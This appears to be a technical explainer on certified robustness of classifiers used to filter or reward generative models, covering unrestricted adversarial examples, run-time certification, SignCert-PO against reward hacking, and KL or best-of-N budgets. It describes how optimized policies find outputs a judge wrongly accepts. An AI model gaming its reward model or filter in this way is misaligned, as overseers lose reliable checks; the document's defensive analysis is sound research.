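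The certificates provide evidence about outputs on new pictures from the same source as the anchors. If 60% of 500 randomly chosen test pictures are correctly classified and certified, then about 60% of new pictures from that source would be too, give or take four percentage points. An optimized policy is a different source, so the estimate doesn't apply to the pictures it produces.

A classifier's errors can be too rare for random testing to find and still be easy to find by searching. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier result on a synthetic high-dimensional dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a classifier that was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. A test on 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly have found none. Image data may be less extreme than this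 synthetic dataset.

The errors can also come from simple extrapolation. The ramp in the one-dimensional example is a straight line that continues past the data, and ReLU networks are often highly confident far from their training data for much the same reason.

The publisher could get the most direct evidence by sampling the optimized policy's pictures that the classifier accepts and asking reviewers to judge them. Using a second classifier as the judge is cheaper but less reliable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper about adversarial research on language models, that an output filter similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score while failing in the same cases as the judge. A policy trained against one classifier could score well on a similar one for the same reason.

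### Generated images that certified classifiers get wrong

Several research groups have used generators to look for classifier errors far from any existing image. Song, Kushman and colleagues tested two certified classifiers of MNIST digits in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018). They define an *unrestricted adversarial example* as an image whose true class, as judged by people, differs from the classifier's answer, however far the image is from the dataset.

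Song and colleagues trained a generator to draw a requested digit, then searched its latent values for images that a certified classifier did not label as that digit. They produced 1,000 such images per digit for each classifier. To check whether each image really showed the requested digit, they had five people label it and took the majority label. On real MNIST digits, this procedure gave the official label 99.6% of the time.

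For one classifier, the certificates guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can cause errors on at most 35.0% of digits. For the other, the limit is 5.8%. People saw the requested digit in 86.6% of the images made for the first classifier and 88.8% of those made for the second, so the classifier with much stronger certificates was no harder to fool in this way. The results varied by digit, and when the requested digit was a 1, people saw it only about half the time.

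The confirmed images almost certainly lie outside the correctly certified neighborhoods. The classifier gives any image within 0.1 of a correctly certified digit the same label as that digit, so that label would be wrong only if so small a change made people see a different digit. Song and colleagues say they haven't broken the certified defenses, because the certificates never covered images like these.

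A search over a generator's latent values often succeeds because small changes to many values add up. Suppose the score is roughly linear in the latent values, so that s ≈ w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ + b. Moving every latent value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by about ε(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|). With 100 latent values and weights of about 0.5, a step of only 0.1 in each raises the score by about 5. The generator can turn such a step into a large change in pixels, so the resulting image may lie outside every certified neighborhood.

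Certified classifiers also make some of these errors on images that weren't optimized against them. Song and colleagues made images to fool a different network, kept the ones that people confirmed, and showed them to other classifiers. Two ordinarily trained networks labeled 95.1% and 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 77.1% and 84.3% for the certified classifiers. The certified classifiers were also less accurate on ordinary digits, but by a smaller margin (95.8% and 98.2%, compared with more than 99%). When the images contained additional noise, one certified classifier did about as well as the better ordinary network, and the other did worse than both. At least on this dataset, certification near the anchors was not associated with better accuracy elsewhere.

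A filter that removes unrealistic pictures might not catch these errors. Song and colleagues asked people to tell real digits from digits that were either generated or altered with conventional pixel changes. The pixel changes were large enough to fool the classifier about as often as the generated digits did. Guessing would give 50%. For one classifier, people identified 92.9% of the altered digits but only 76.8% of the generated ones. For the other, they identified 87.6% of the altered digits and 78.2% of the generated ones.

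Later work extended the finding to larger images. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used a generator with separate controls for an image's style and its fine random detail. They tested a classifier certified with randomized smoothing, then the leading way to certify networks on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 21.7% and 37.8% on two sets of generated images.

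Generated images do not always fool classifiers much more often than conventional attacks do. *AdvDiff* (2023) reports that images from a diffusion model fooled a range of ImageNet defenses 36.8% of the time on average, compared with 30.7% for a standard attack with small perturbations. Those defenses may not have had certificates, so the result is weaker evidence about certified classifiers.

All of these experiments searched for mistakes, whereas a policy is optimized for high scores. Optimization leads the policy to a wrongly accepted output only if that output scores at least as well as the good ones. If the ramp in the one-dimensional example leveled off at 0.9, the classifier would still wrongly accept x = 10, but the highest score would be at x = 1. The experiments therefore show that errors outside the certified region can be common, realistic and easy to reach with gradients, but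 not how often a policy optimized only for high scores would produce them.

### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest on this problem. Classifiers would have the deliberately easy task of telling pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles, and could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have full access to the classifier and could submit any picture, with no limit on its distance from existing ones.

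A single picture would defeat a defense if all the human judges agreed on what it showed and the classifier confidently gave the other answer. Classifiers could abstain on any picture from an attacker, but they had to answer correctly on 80% of a private set of clean pictures, so that abstaining on everything wouldn't win. The first defense to survive for 90 days would earn half the prize money.

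These rules match the publisher's problem much more closely than a certificate does. The publisher also needs a classifier that never confidently accepts a bad picture, wherever it comes from, and it can tolerate rejecting some good ones.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up before the two-sided contest, with three fixed sets of attack images. Two sets had small pixel changes, and the third had spatial changes such as rotation. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) promised to open the contest once someone had conclusively beaten the warm-up.

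The project's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the results. An ordinary ImageNet network scored 1.6% and 4.0% on the two sets with small pixel changes. An entry from January 2019 scored 100% and 95.0%. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on every set. The organizers said they were verifying that entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

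The unrestricted contest doesn't seem to have launched. The repository still describes it as in preparation, and the repository's catalog entry on Good First Issue, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, dates the last change to September 2020. The perfect score is therefore evidence about fixed attacks only, and nobody tested whether the winning classifier would have survived 90 days of new pictures. Brown and colleagues had expected some entries to do well on the warm-up by fitting its particular attacks, and they gave this as a reason for holding the unrestricted contest.

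### The dispute over small perturbations

Some researchers who worked on adversarial examples doubted that small perturbations were the right thing to study. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defenses assumed an attacker who can only make small changes to a random example from the data. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice and found no convincing case. For example, spammers write their messages from scratch, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

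They suggest classifying attackers by the inputs they can supply. Some must keep their changes unnoticeable, some may change anything except the essential content, and some can submit any input. The publisher's generator belongs to the last group because it has no starting picture and nothing to preserve.

Gilmer and colleagues also consider who moves first. A defender who moves second can collect the attacker's inputs and train on them. The publisher fixes its classifier first and then trains a generator against it, so the classifier is in the weaker position.

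The simplest argument in "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" involves no perturbation. In the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary test examples until the classifier gets one wrong. All the defenses surveyed in the paper were open to this attack because none had perfect test accuracy. Many were more open to it than undefended networks because the training that made them robust had also lowered their accuracy. Certified networks also lose accuracy, as the CIFAR-10 results from the 2026 verification competition illustrate. Best-of-N resembles a test set attack, since it draws ordinary outputs from the reference policy and keeps one that the classifier may have overrated.

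Gilmer and colleagues also tested how well robustness to small changes carries over to other changes. They used the strongest MNIST defense of the time, a classifier trained but not certified to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background and left the digit readable.

The rule about small changes lets researchers test a classifier on vast numbers of new inputs without human review, because an input very close to a labeled example almost always deserves the same label. Farther away, people have to judge each input, as they did for Song and colleagues. Gilmer and colleagues describe the small neighborhood as a way of propagating labels and note that it covers only a tiny part of the input space. The certified region is also small because labels can be carried over without human review only to nearby inputs.

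Ian Goodfellow coauthored this critique but disagreed with part of it. He had helped introduce the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping its solutions would carry over to harder problems. The paper reports that they mostly haven't. In a separate passage, Goodfellow argues that basic research on small perturbations may still help security later, and that the total volume of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and reuse them.

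Goodfellow also proposes choosing between accuracy and robustness by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison from the paper, one robust model was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of inputs. Goodfellow considers it too pessimistic, in most applications, to assume that an attacker is always present. When a classifier is a training target, however, every input comes from a system optimizing against it. This favors robustness over ordinary accuracy, but only robustness to the changes the policy makes.

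More recently, Rando and colleagues argued for working on small, well-defined problems. They call robustness within a norm ball necessary but not sufficient for real robustness, and say that researchers still haven't achieved it after a decade of work. They think a field that can't solve carefully limited problems has little hope of solving the vaguer ones that language models raise. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that later attacks defeated more than 50 published defenses, and that the field responded with public leaderboards and common rules that made results comparable. Certified results are even less likely to be overturned by later attacks, because a valid proof covers every possible attack within its radius.

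Rando and colleagues also explain why the neighborhood makes less sense for some safety requirements. Turning a cat into a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, because the correct answer changes too, so the attacker has to stay close to the original for the result to count as an error. A requirement that a model never produce harmful text doesn't depend on any original, so there is no natural point to measure from. The publisher's requirement is of this kind, because whether a picture is unsuitable doesn't depend on its resemblance to a test picture.

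The remaining disagreement is about how people use certificates. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on certified robustness and security, that the word "guarantee" may lead developers to neglect other safeguards. They accept that any improvement in robustness still makes a model more secure, but think certificates are likely to create a false sense of security anyway.

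Robustness to small changes still matters to the publisher because a generator trained on the pixel gradient could learn to add a faint pattern instead of learning to draw suitable pictures, if that pattern is enough to make the classifier accept an unsuitable one. If a verifier finds such a pattern near even one unsuitable test picture, the publisher has good reason not to train against that classifier. If the verifier instead certifies the rejection, adding a faint pattern won't work on that picture or its close copies, but it might still work on new unsuitable pictures that the generator draws.

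## Certifying each output as it is produced

Certificates around test pictures rarely apply to a generator's pictures, because the two are usually far apart. The publisher can instead compute a new certificate around each picture the generator produces. Each output is then its own anchor, so it passes the distance check automatically.

### Procedure and cost

The publisher chooses a radius r in advance. When the generator produces a picture y, the classifier accepts or rejects it, and a verifier tries to prove that the classifier's decision is the same everywhere within r of y. The publisher uses the picture only if the classifier accepts it and the proof succeeds. Otherwise, the publisher discards it or sends it to a reviewer. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe this as the standard use of a certificate at test time, which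 is to trust the prediction if the certificate holds and abstain if it doesn't.

*Robust and Accurate* (2022) explains that a classifier using randomized smoothing normally abstains unless the lower confidence limit for the winning vote share is above one half. A publisher who requires a radius r needs a higher limit, at least Φ(r/σ). With σ = 0.5, the limit must be at least 84.1% for a radius of 0.5 and 97.7% for a radius of 1.0.

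The computation needed to certify an output varies enormously between methods. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 passes through the network for each image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 for the certificate. Branch and bound can run for many minutes on a single input without reaching a result. Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change need only one pass, according to Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, also found the run-time overhead negligible. But low-precision arithmetic can make such certificates useless. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) tested six classifiers of this kind with a method that accounts for rounding errors, and the method couldn't certify any input in 16-bit arithmetic.

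Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose a low-compute substitute for smoothing that needs 51 passes. It approves an image if the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a few hundred sample images, so that on average at most 5% of future inputs get approval even though a small change has flipped the verdict. This bound holds only if the future inputs, before any small changes, come from the same distribution as the samples. Training a generator against the classifier breaks that assumption because it changes the distribution of the generator's images.

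Full smoothing certificates don't depend on the distribution, but each has a small chance of being wrong, up to 0.1% in Cohen and colleagues' setup. If a generator produces a million pictures that should all fail, about 1,000 could pass by chance, and a publisher who keeps only the pictures that pass would keep all of these.

The procedure also rejects many ordinary inputs. On ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified 70.1% of images at a Euclidean radius of 0.14 and 54.7% at a radius of 0.5. These figures include images it labeled incorrectly. For a classifier that sorts news texts by topic, the certified share of texts fell from 89.3% for one edit to 14.6% for five.

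### Outputs that the filter removes

Run-time certification stops the faint patterns that a generator might learn to add. Suppose the classifier rejects an unsuitable picture u, and the generator adds a pattern of size r or less that makes the classifier accept it. The result is within r of u, but the classifier gives u a different verdict, so the result can't have a valid certificate of radius r. Unlike certificates around test pictures, this works even if nobody has ever seen u.

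More generally, the filter removes outputs that the classifier accepts only because they are just inside a decision boundary, but it doesn't remove wrongly accepted outputs farther from a boundary. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the good outputs are between 0 and 2, and the classifier also wrongly accepts everything above 4. Requiring a radius of 0.5 removes the outputs from 4 to 4.5, one twelfth of the wrongly accepted range, but keeps x = 10, the output with the highest score. It also removes half of the good range, because outputs below 0.5 or above 1.5 are too close to a boundary.

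Optimizing a policy against a classifier tends to produce outputs that pass certification. In a two-class network with a Lipschitz bound of 1, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score, so requiring a radius of r only raises the acceptance threshold from 0 to r. With smoothing, the radius increases with the vote share, but not necessarily with the underlying network's confidence. Training a policy to maximize the score or the vote share moves its outputs away from the decision boundary anyway, whether or not they have the property the classifier is meant to detect.

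### Stable verdicts and correct verdicts

A certificate shows that a verdict is stable, but the verdict may still be wrong. Certifying correctness would require the true label at run time, and Brau and colleagues say that no current approach comes close to providing it.

Reviewers have labeled the test pictures. If the classifier agrees with their label on a test picture, a certificate extends that checked verdict to nearby pictures. A new picture has no label from a reviewer. The publisher could ask for one, but then the reviewer's judgment would be the evidence that the picture is suitable, and the certificate would add little.

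Published definitions sometimes include the true label, which can hide this difference. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) counts a text as certified only if the classifier gives it the correct label, toxic or safe, under every small change to its embeddings. Nobody can apply that definition to a chatbot's new reply without already knowing whether the reply is toxic. A run-time system can check only that the classifier's label stays the same under those changes.

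### Valid certificates for wrong classes

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that a classifier can certify a wrong label with a large radius. They altered natural images so that a person would still see the original object, but a certified classifier would give the wrong label and certify it. The alterations were larger than the certified radius, so they didn't contradict any certificate for the original image. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labeled a black swan as a hook and certified that label with a large radius.

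They first tested smoothed classifiers with different amounts of noise. For every CIFAR-10 validation image on which the classifier didn't abstain, they found an altered version with a certificate for a wrong class. The table compares the average certified radii in the Euclidean norm.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Altered images, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
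| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the misclassified altered images had larger certified radii than natural images at every noise level, so a stricter radius requirement would reject natural images faster than altered ones. On ImageNet, the altered images had clearly smaller radii than natural ones at the two higher noise levels. This may be partly because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each image, to save compute.

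They found the same problem with certificates from bound propagation. For the larger of two groups of CIFAR-10 networks, trained for a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, an average of 28.8% of natural images received the correct label and a certificate. Of the altered images, 32.7% received a wrong label and a certificate.

All of these certificates are valid, and Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that certificates are not always good indicators of accuracy. As in the earlier experiments with generated images, the researchers searched for mistakes, so their results don't show how often the publisher's generator would produce such pictures. However, if the publisher rewards the generator for pictures with large certified radii, training favors pictures from regions where the classifier is confident, including regions where it is wrong.

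### True classes that change inside the neighborhood

A valid certificate around a correctly classified picture can also cover pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The certificate guarantees that the classifier's output stays the same within the radius, but the true class may change there. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call a classifier excessively invariant if it ignores changes that matter for the task.

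The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. It is perfectly robust, so a publisher whose classifier accepted everything could certify every picture at any radius. A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most small pixel changes disappear in the rounding, which makes the classifier very robust in maximum norm. But two images in which people see different digits can become identical after rounding, and the classifier must then give both the same label.

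Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a certified MNIST classifier for this failure. Its certificates prove that it labels at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The researchers used a program to alter 100 test digits within that limit, to try to change which digit people would see. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labeled the altered images.

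At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the 100 automatically altered images and 88% of the handmade ones. On the automatically altered images, the classifier gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The classifier behaved as its certificates guaranteed, but the label it gave was often wrong by human judgment.

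Robust training seems to make this failure more common. On automatically altered images that people had relabeled, with changes limited to 0.4, an ordinary network matched people's labels 51% of the time, while five networks designed to resist small changes matched them only 8% to 27% of the time. Ordinary test results don't reveal the problem because MNIST contains few images between one digit and another. Tramèr and colleagues found that rotating and shifting the training images helped, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

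They also explain why choosing a better radius can't fully solve the problem. Let ε* be the distance from a picture x to the nearest picture with a different true class. With a radius above ε*, the certificate covers that picture too, and the classifier must get it wrong. With a smaller radius, the classifier may still misjudge pictures farther away that have the same true class as x. A distance measure that always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes could avoid both errors. But anyone with such a measure could classify every picture perfectly by comparing it with one labeled example of each class, so finding the measure is as hard as the original task.

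The experiment used a much larger radius than the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, so the true class probably changes less often within the usual radius. Small objects remain a problem, because painting over one takes only a small Euclidean change. For the publisher, a small weapon in a character's hand could make a picture unsuitable while changing few pixels. A single edit can also change a text's meaning, as it did in the warning about berries.

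### Sign-Certified Policy Optimization

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compute a different kind of certificate for each output. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), is for language models trained on a reward model's scores. It holds the output fixed and calculates how much the reward model would have to change before training pushed the policy in the opposite direction.

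At each step, the policy writes K completions for the same prompt. The reward model converts completion j into a feature vector h_j and computes the score w·h_j + b, where w and b are the parameters of its last layer, or head. The completion's advantage A_j is its score minus the group's average score. The update makes the completion more likely if A_j is positive and less likely if it is negative. The sign of A_j therefore matters most, because if the reward model gets it wrong, training reinforces a bad completion or suppresses a good one.

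Let h̄ be the group's average feature vector. The constant b cancels when the average is subtracted, so A_j = w·(h_j − h̄). Changing the head from w to w + δ gives

A_j(w + δ) = A_j(w) + δ·(h_j − h̄).

The last term can't be larger in size than ‖δ‖ · ‖h_j − h̄‖, and it reaches that size when δ points along h_j − h̄ or directly against it. The sign is therefore safe as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

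Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

This is the certified sign-preservation radius. It is small if the completion's score is close to the group average or if its features are unusual for the group.

SignCert-PO then replaces each advantage A_j with its worst-case value if the head is wrong by up to ε, which is (1 − ε/Δ_j)A_j. Suppose two completions both have an advantage of 0.6, but their features are at distances of 2 and 6 from the average, so their radii Δ_j are 0.3 and 0.1. With ε = 0.15, the first gets a weight of 0.5 and the second gets −0.5, so the update makes the second less likely even though its score is above average.

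The certificate guarantees that no head within Δ_j of the current one would reverse the sign, provided that the features and the other completions in the group stay the same, but the sign may still be wrong. Ono and colleagues set ε in each batch so that a chosen share of completions, between 10% and 50%, has a radius below ε and therefore a negative weight. They don't estimate ε from the reward model's actual errors, so the true error could be much larger. The certificate also covers only changes to the head. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the radius for changes to all parameters is at most Δ_j. Completions with larger Δ_j did keep their signs more often under random changes to the whole model, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

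To test the method, Ono and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences from a stronger "gold" model, which also judged the final policies. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and following instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. Standard training used Dr.GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The alternatives column gives the best result among three other methods for limiting reward hacking.

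| Task | Policy | Before training | Standard training | Best alternative | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

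SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings and took about as long per step as standard training. On AlpacaFarm, standard training made both policies worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The gain for the larger AlpacaFarm policy, for example, is within one standard deviation.

The largest gain, for Pythia 1B, comes mostly from avoiding a late collapse. Standard training reached an average of 55.8% at its best point, then fell to 21.0%. A publisher could have kept most of the benefit by stopping at that best point, but finding it requires a reliable judge. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model to choose each method's settings, which is impossible if the classifier is the only judge.

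Much of the benefit also doesn't depend on the exact radius. When Ono and colleagues weighted completions by the size of the advantage alone, the win rate was 54.3%. The completions with the lowest weights mainly had small advantages, while the distance of the features from the average varied much less. In these runs, SignCert-PO mostly discounted completions with advantages near zero, much as run-time certification rejects outputs near a decision boundary. An output that the reward model greatly overrates can still have a large radius and keep most of its weight.

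SignCert-PO can also perform worse than standard training. When the Pythia 1B reward model had trained on 20 rounds of preference data, standard training reached 64.1%, while SignCert-PO reached between 43.0% and 56.1% depending on its settings. Ono and colleagues attribute the lower performance at this stage to overfitting in the reward model. SignCert-PO still needs a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With a very weak penalty, the gold model's scores collapsed under both methods.

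## Limiting how far the policy may move

Certifying each output still lets the policy search everywhere for pictures that the classifier confidently gets wrong. The publisher can instead restrict the search, most strictly by allowing only outputs inside the certified region. A looser restriction is a divergence budget, which lets the policy produce any output but limits how far its output distribution may move from that of a reference policy, such as the generator before it was trained against the classifier.

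### Confining outputs to the certified region

To confine the generator, the engineer keeps only the anchors that reviewers labeled suitable and that the classifier provably accepts. The publisher then either discards every picture outside the neighborhoods of these anchors or projects it onto the nearest one. In the Euclidean norm, projecting a picture y onto the neighborhood with anchor x and radius r gives

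y′ = x + r(y − x)/‖y − x‖.

In maximum norm, projection moves each pixel value of y just far enough to bring it within r of the same pixel in x.

The certificates now constrain the policy. However much the policy is optimized, the classifier accepts every picture the publisher uses, and each one is within a known distance of a picture that a reviewer approved. In the one-dimensional example, the only accepted anchor was x = 1, with a radius of 0.5. Projection moves x = 10, the wrongly accepted output with the highest score, to x = 1.5, which is a good output.

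Confinement removes nearly all novelty from the publisher's pictures. If a picture is 10 units from the nearest anchor and that anchor's radius is 0.5, projection removes 95% of the difference, and the result is the anchor with faint changes. Discarding pictures that fall outside the radii leaves the others unaltered, but at current radii almost none will pass. If one in a million passes, the generator has to produce a million pictures on average for each usable one. Training the generator to produce more pictures that pass would teach it to copy anchors.

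Confinement also leaves any errors inside the neighborhoods, and a policy that searches a neighborhood for its highest score may find one.

Confining the policy to near-copies of checked outputs makes more sense where near-copies are useful. A delivery robot could choose among 200 steering sequences that engineers have checked and make small corrections to the one it picks. Certificates could cover those corrections, provided that a small correction can't make a safe sequence harmful.

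### Three bounds on wrongly accepted outputs

A divergence budget lets the policy produce new pictures. It relies on how often the classifier is wrong about the reference policy's outputs and doesn't use the certificates. Let p be the probability that the classifier wrongly accepts a single output drawn from the reference policy, and let q be the same probability for the optimized policy. The upper bound on q depends on how the publisher limits the policy's movement.

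Best-of-N can return a wrongly accepted output only if at least one of its N draws is such an output, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the N individual chances. So

q ≤ N·p.

For a policy trained in some other way, the publisher can limit the *coverage coefficient* C. If the optimized policy gives output y probability π(y) and the reference policy gives it probability π₀(y), then C is the average of the ratio w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) over the optimized policy's outputs. C equals 1 if the two policies are identical and grows as the optimized policy concentrates on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces.

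To get a bound from C, let b(y) be 1 if y is a wrongly accepted output and 0 otherwise. Then q is the average of w(y)·b(y) over the reference policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Under the reference policy, the average of w² is C and the average of b² is p, so

q ≤ √(C·p).

The most common budget limits the KL divergence, which is the average of ln w(y) over the optimized policy's outputs. Sorting outputs into two groups, the wrongly accepted ones and all others, can't increase the KL divergence. This gives

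KL ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is at least q ln(1/p) − ln 2, because the entropy of a two-way split never exceeds ln 2. Rearranging gives

q ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

The table evaluates the three bounds for several values of p.

| p | Best-of-N, N = 1,000 | C = 10⁴ | KL = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
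| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001 | 0.24 |

These formulas don't use a certified radius, but they do require a value for p, which the publisher can estimate by having reviewers judge random outputs from the reference policy. If reviewers find no wrongly accepted outputs among n pictures, p could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that p is at most 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about three million reviewed pictures. Reviewing 10,000 would show only that p is below about 0.0003, in which case best-of-100 would return a wrongly accepted picture at most about 3% of the time.

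Using a small N may not reduce quality much. *From Curiosity to Caution* analyzes a model in which the true quality of the reference policy's outputs follows a normal distribution. In this model, even a perfect judge choosing among N outputs improves quality by at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations on average. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 raises this maximum gain from 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations but makes the bound N·p 100 times larger.

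The budget also has to apply to the policy's outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that limiting the number of edits to a model's instructions doesn't by itself limit the KL divergence, because one edit can change the model's behavior a lot.

### Why a KL budget protects least

The KL bound falls only with the logarithm of p. At a KL of 6, lowering the bound to 0.001 would require a p of about 10⁻²⁹⁰⁷, which no amount of testing could establish.

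A better proof wouldn't tighten the bound much, because some policies nearly reach it. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and a policy returns wrongly accepted outputs 48% of the time but otherwise behaves like the reference policy. It makes those outputs 480,000 times more likely, but the natural logarithm of that ratio is only about 13. The KL divergence, which averages the log ratio over all the policy's outputs, is about 6. The coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself, so it is about 230,000, far above a budget of 10⁴.

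Best-of-N is safer still because it never makes any output more than N times as likely. Its KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, a formula used by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which gives 5.9 for N = 1,000. This is almost the same as the KL divergence of the policy in the previous paragraph, but best-of-1,000 returns a wrongly accepted output at most 0.1% of the time. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

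A coverage budget always implies a KL budget, because the KL divergence is never larger than ln C. Capping C at 10⁴, for example, keeps the KL divergence below 9.3. The reverse doesn't hold, since a policy can have a small KL divergence and an enormous C. Both KL and ln C are Rényi divergences, the family used in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's formula for best-of-N implies that the best-of-N policy has a C of at most N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2.

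The choice of measure matters less when policies can't move far. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that KL regularization is worse than a penalty based on C in the worst case, but that the two measures stay close when the available policies allow only small deviations. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that q is at most p + √(KL/2). This bound is better than the logarithmic one for very small budgets. With p = 10⁻⁶, the KL divergence must be below about 0.005.

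### Coverage limits what any method can achieve

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much quality a policy must lose because its score is imperfect. They measure the score's error by ε², the average squared difference between the score and the true reward over the reference policy's outputs. If the score and the reward are both 0 or 1, ε² is the classifier's error rate.

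They prove that for any method of selecting outputs with the score, there is a case in which it falls short of some better policy by at least

¼√(C·ε²),

where C is now the coverage coefficient of that better policy, which can be any value from 16 up to the largest possible. With C = 10⁴ and ε² = 10⁻⁶, the unavoidable loss is 0.025. If good outputs are rare under the reference policy, a method has to move far to find them, and a small average error no longer ensures a small error where it ends up.

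Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. Huang and colleagues bound its shortfall, up to constants, by the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to C/N, up to a logarithmic factor, and shrinks with N because more draws are likelier to include a good output. The second is √(N·ε²). Best-of-N makes no output more than N times likelier, so the average squared error on the chosen outputs is at most N·ε², and the average error is at most its square root. With ε² = 10⁻⁶, the second term is about 0.03 for N = 1,000 and 1 for N = 1,000,000.

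Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate. Even with the best N, the loss can scale with ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for all methods scales with ε. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger. Best-of-N falls short because N controls both how widely it searches and how much it relies on the score.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It aims to produce output y with probability

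π₀(y) · max(0, (s(y) − λ)/β),

where s(y) is the score, β sets the degree of caution, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm draws N outputs to estimate λ. It then goes through a batch of outputs, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. This distribution is the best possible trade-off between a high average score and a penalty of β(C − 1)/2, so the method penalizes the coverage coefficient directly.

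An output's weight grows only linearly with its score. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no output is more than 11 times as likely under the target distribution as under the reference policy, so q is at most 11p. The best policy under a KL penalty instead multiplies each reference probability by e^(s(y)/β) and then rescales the results. With the same β and range of scores, it can make an output up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

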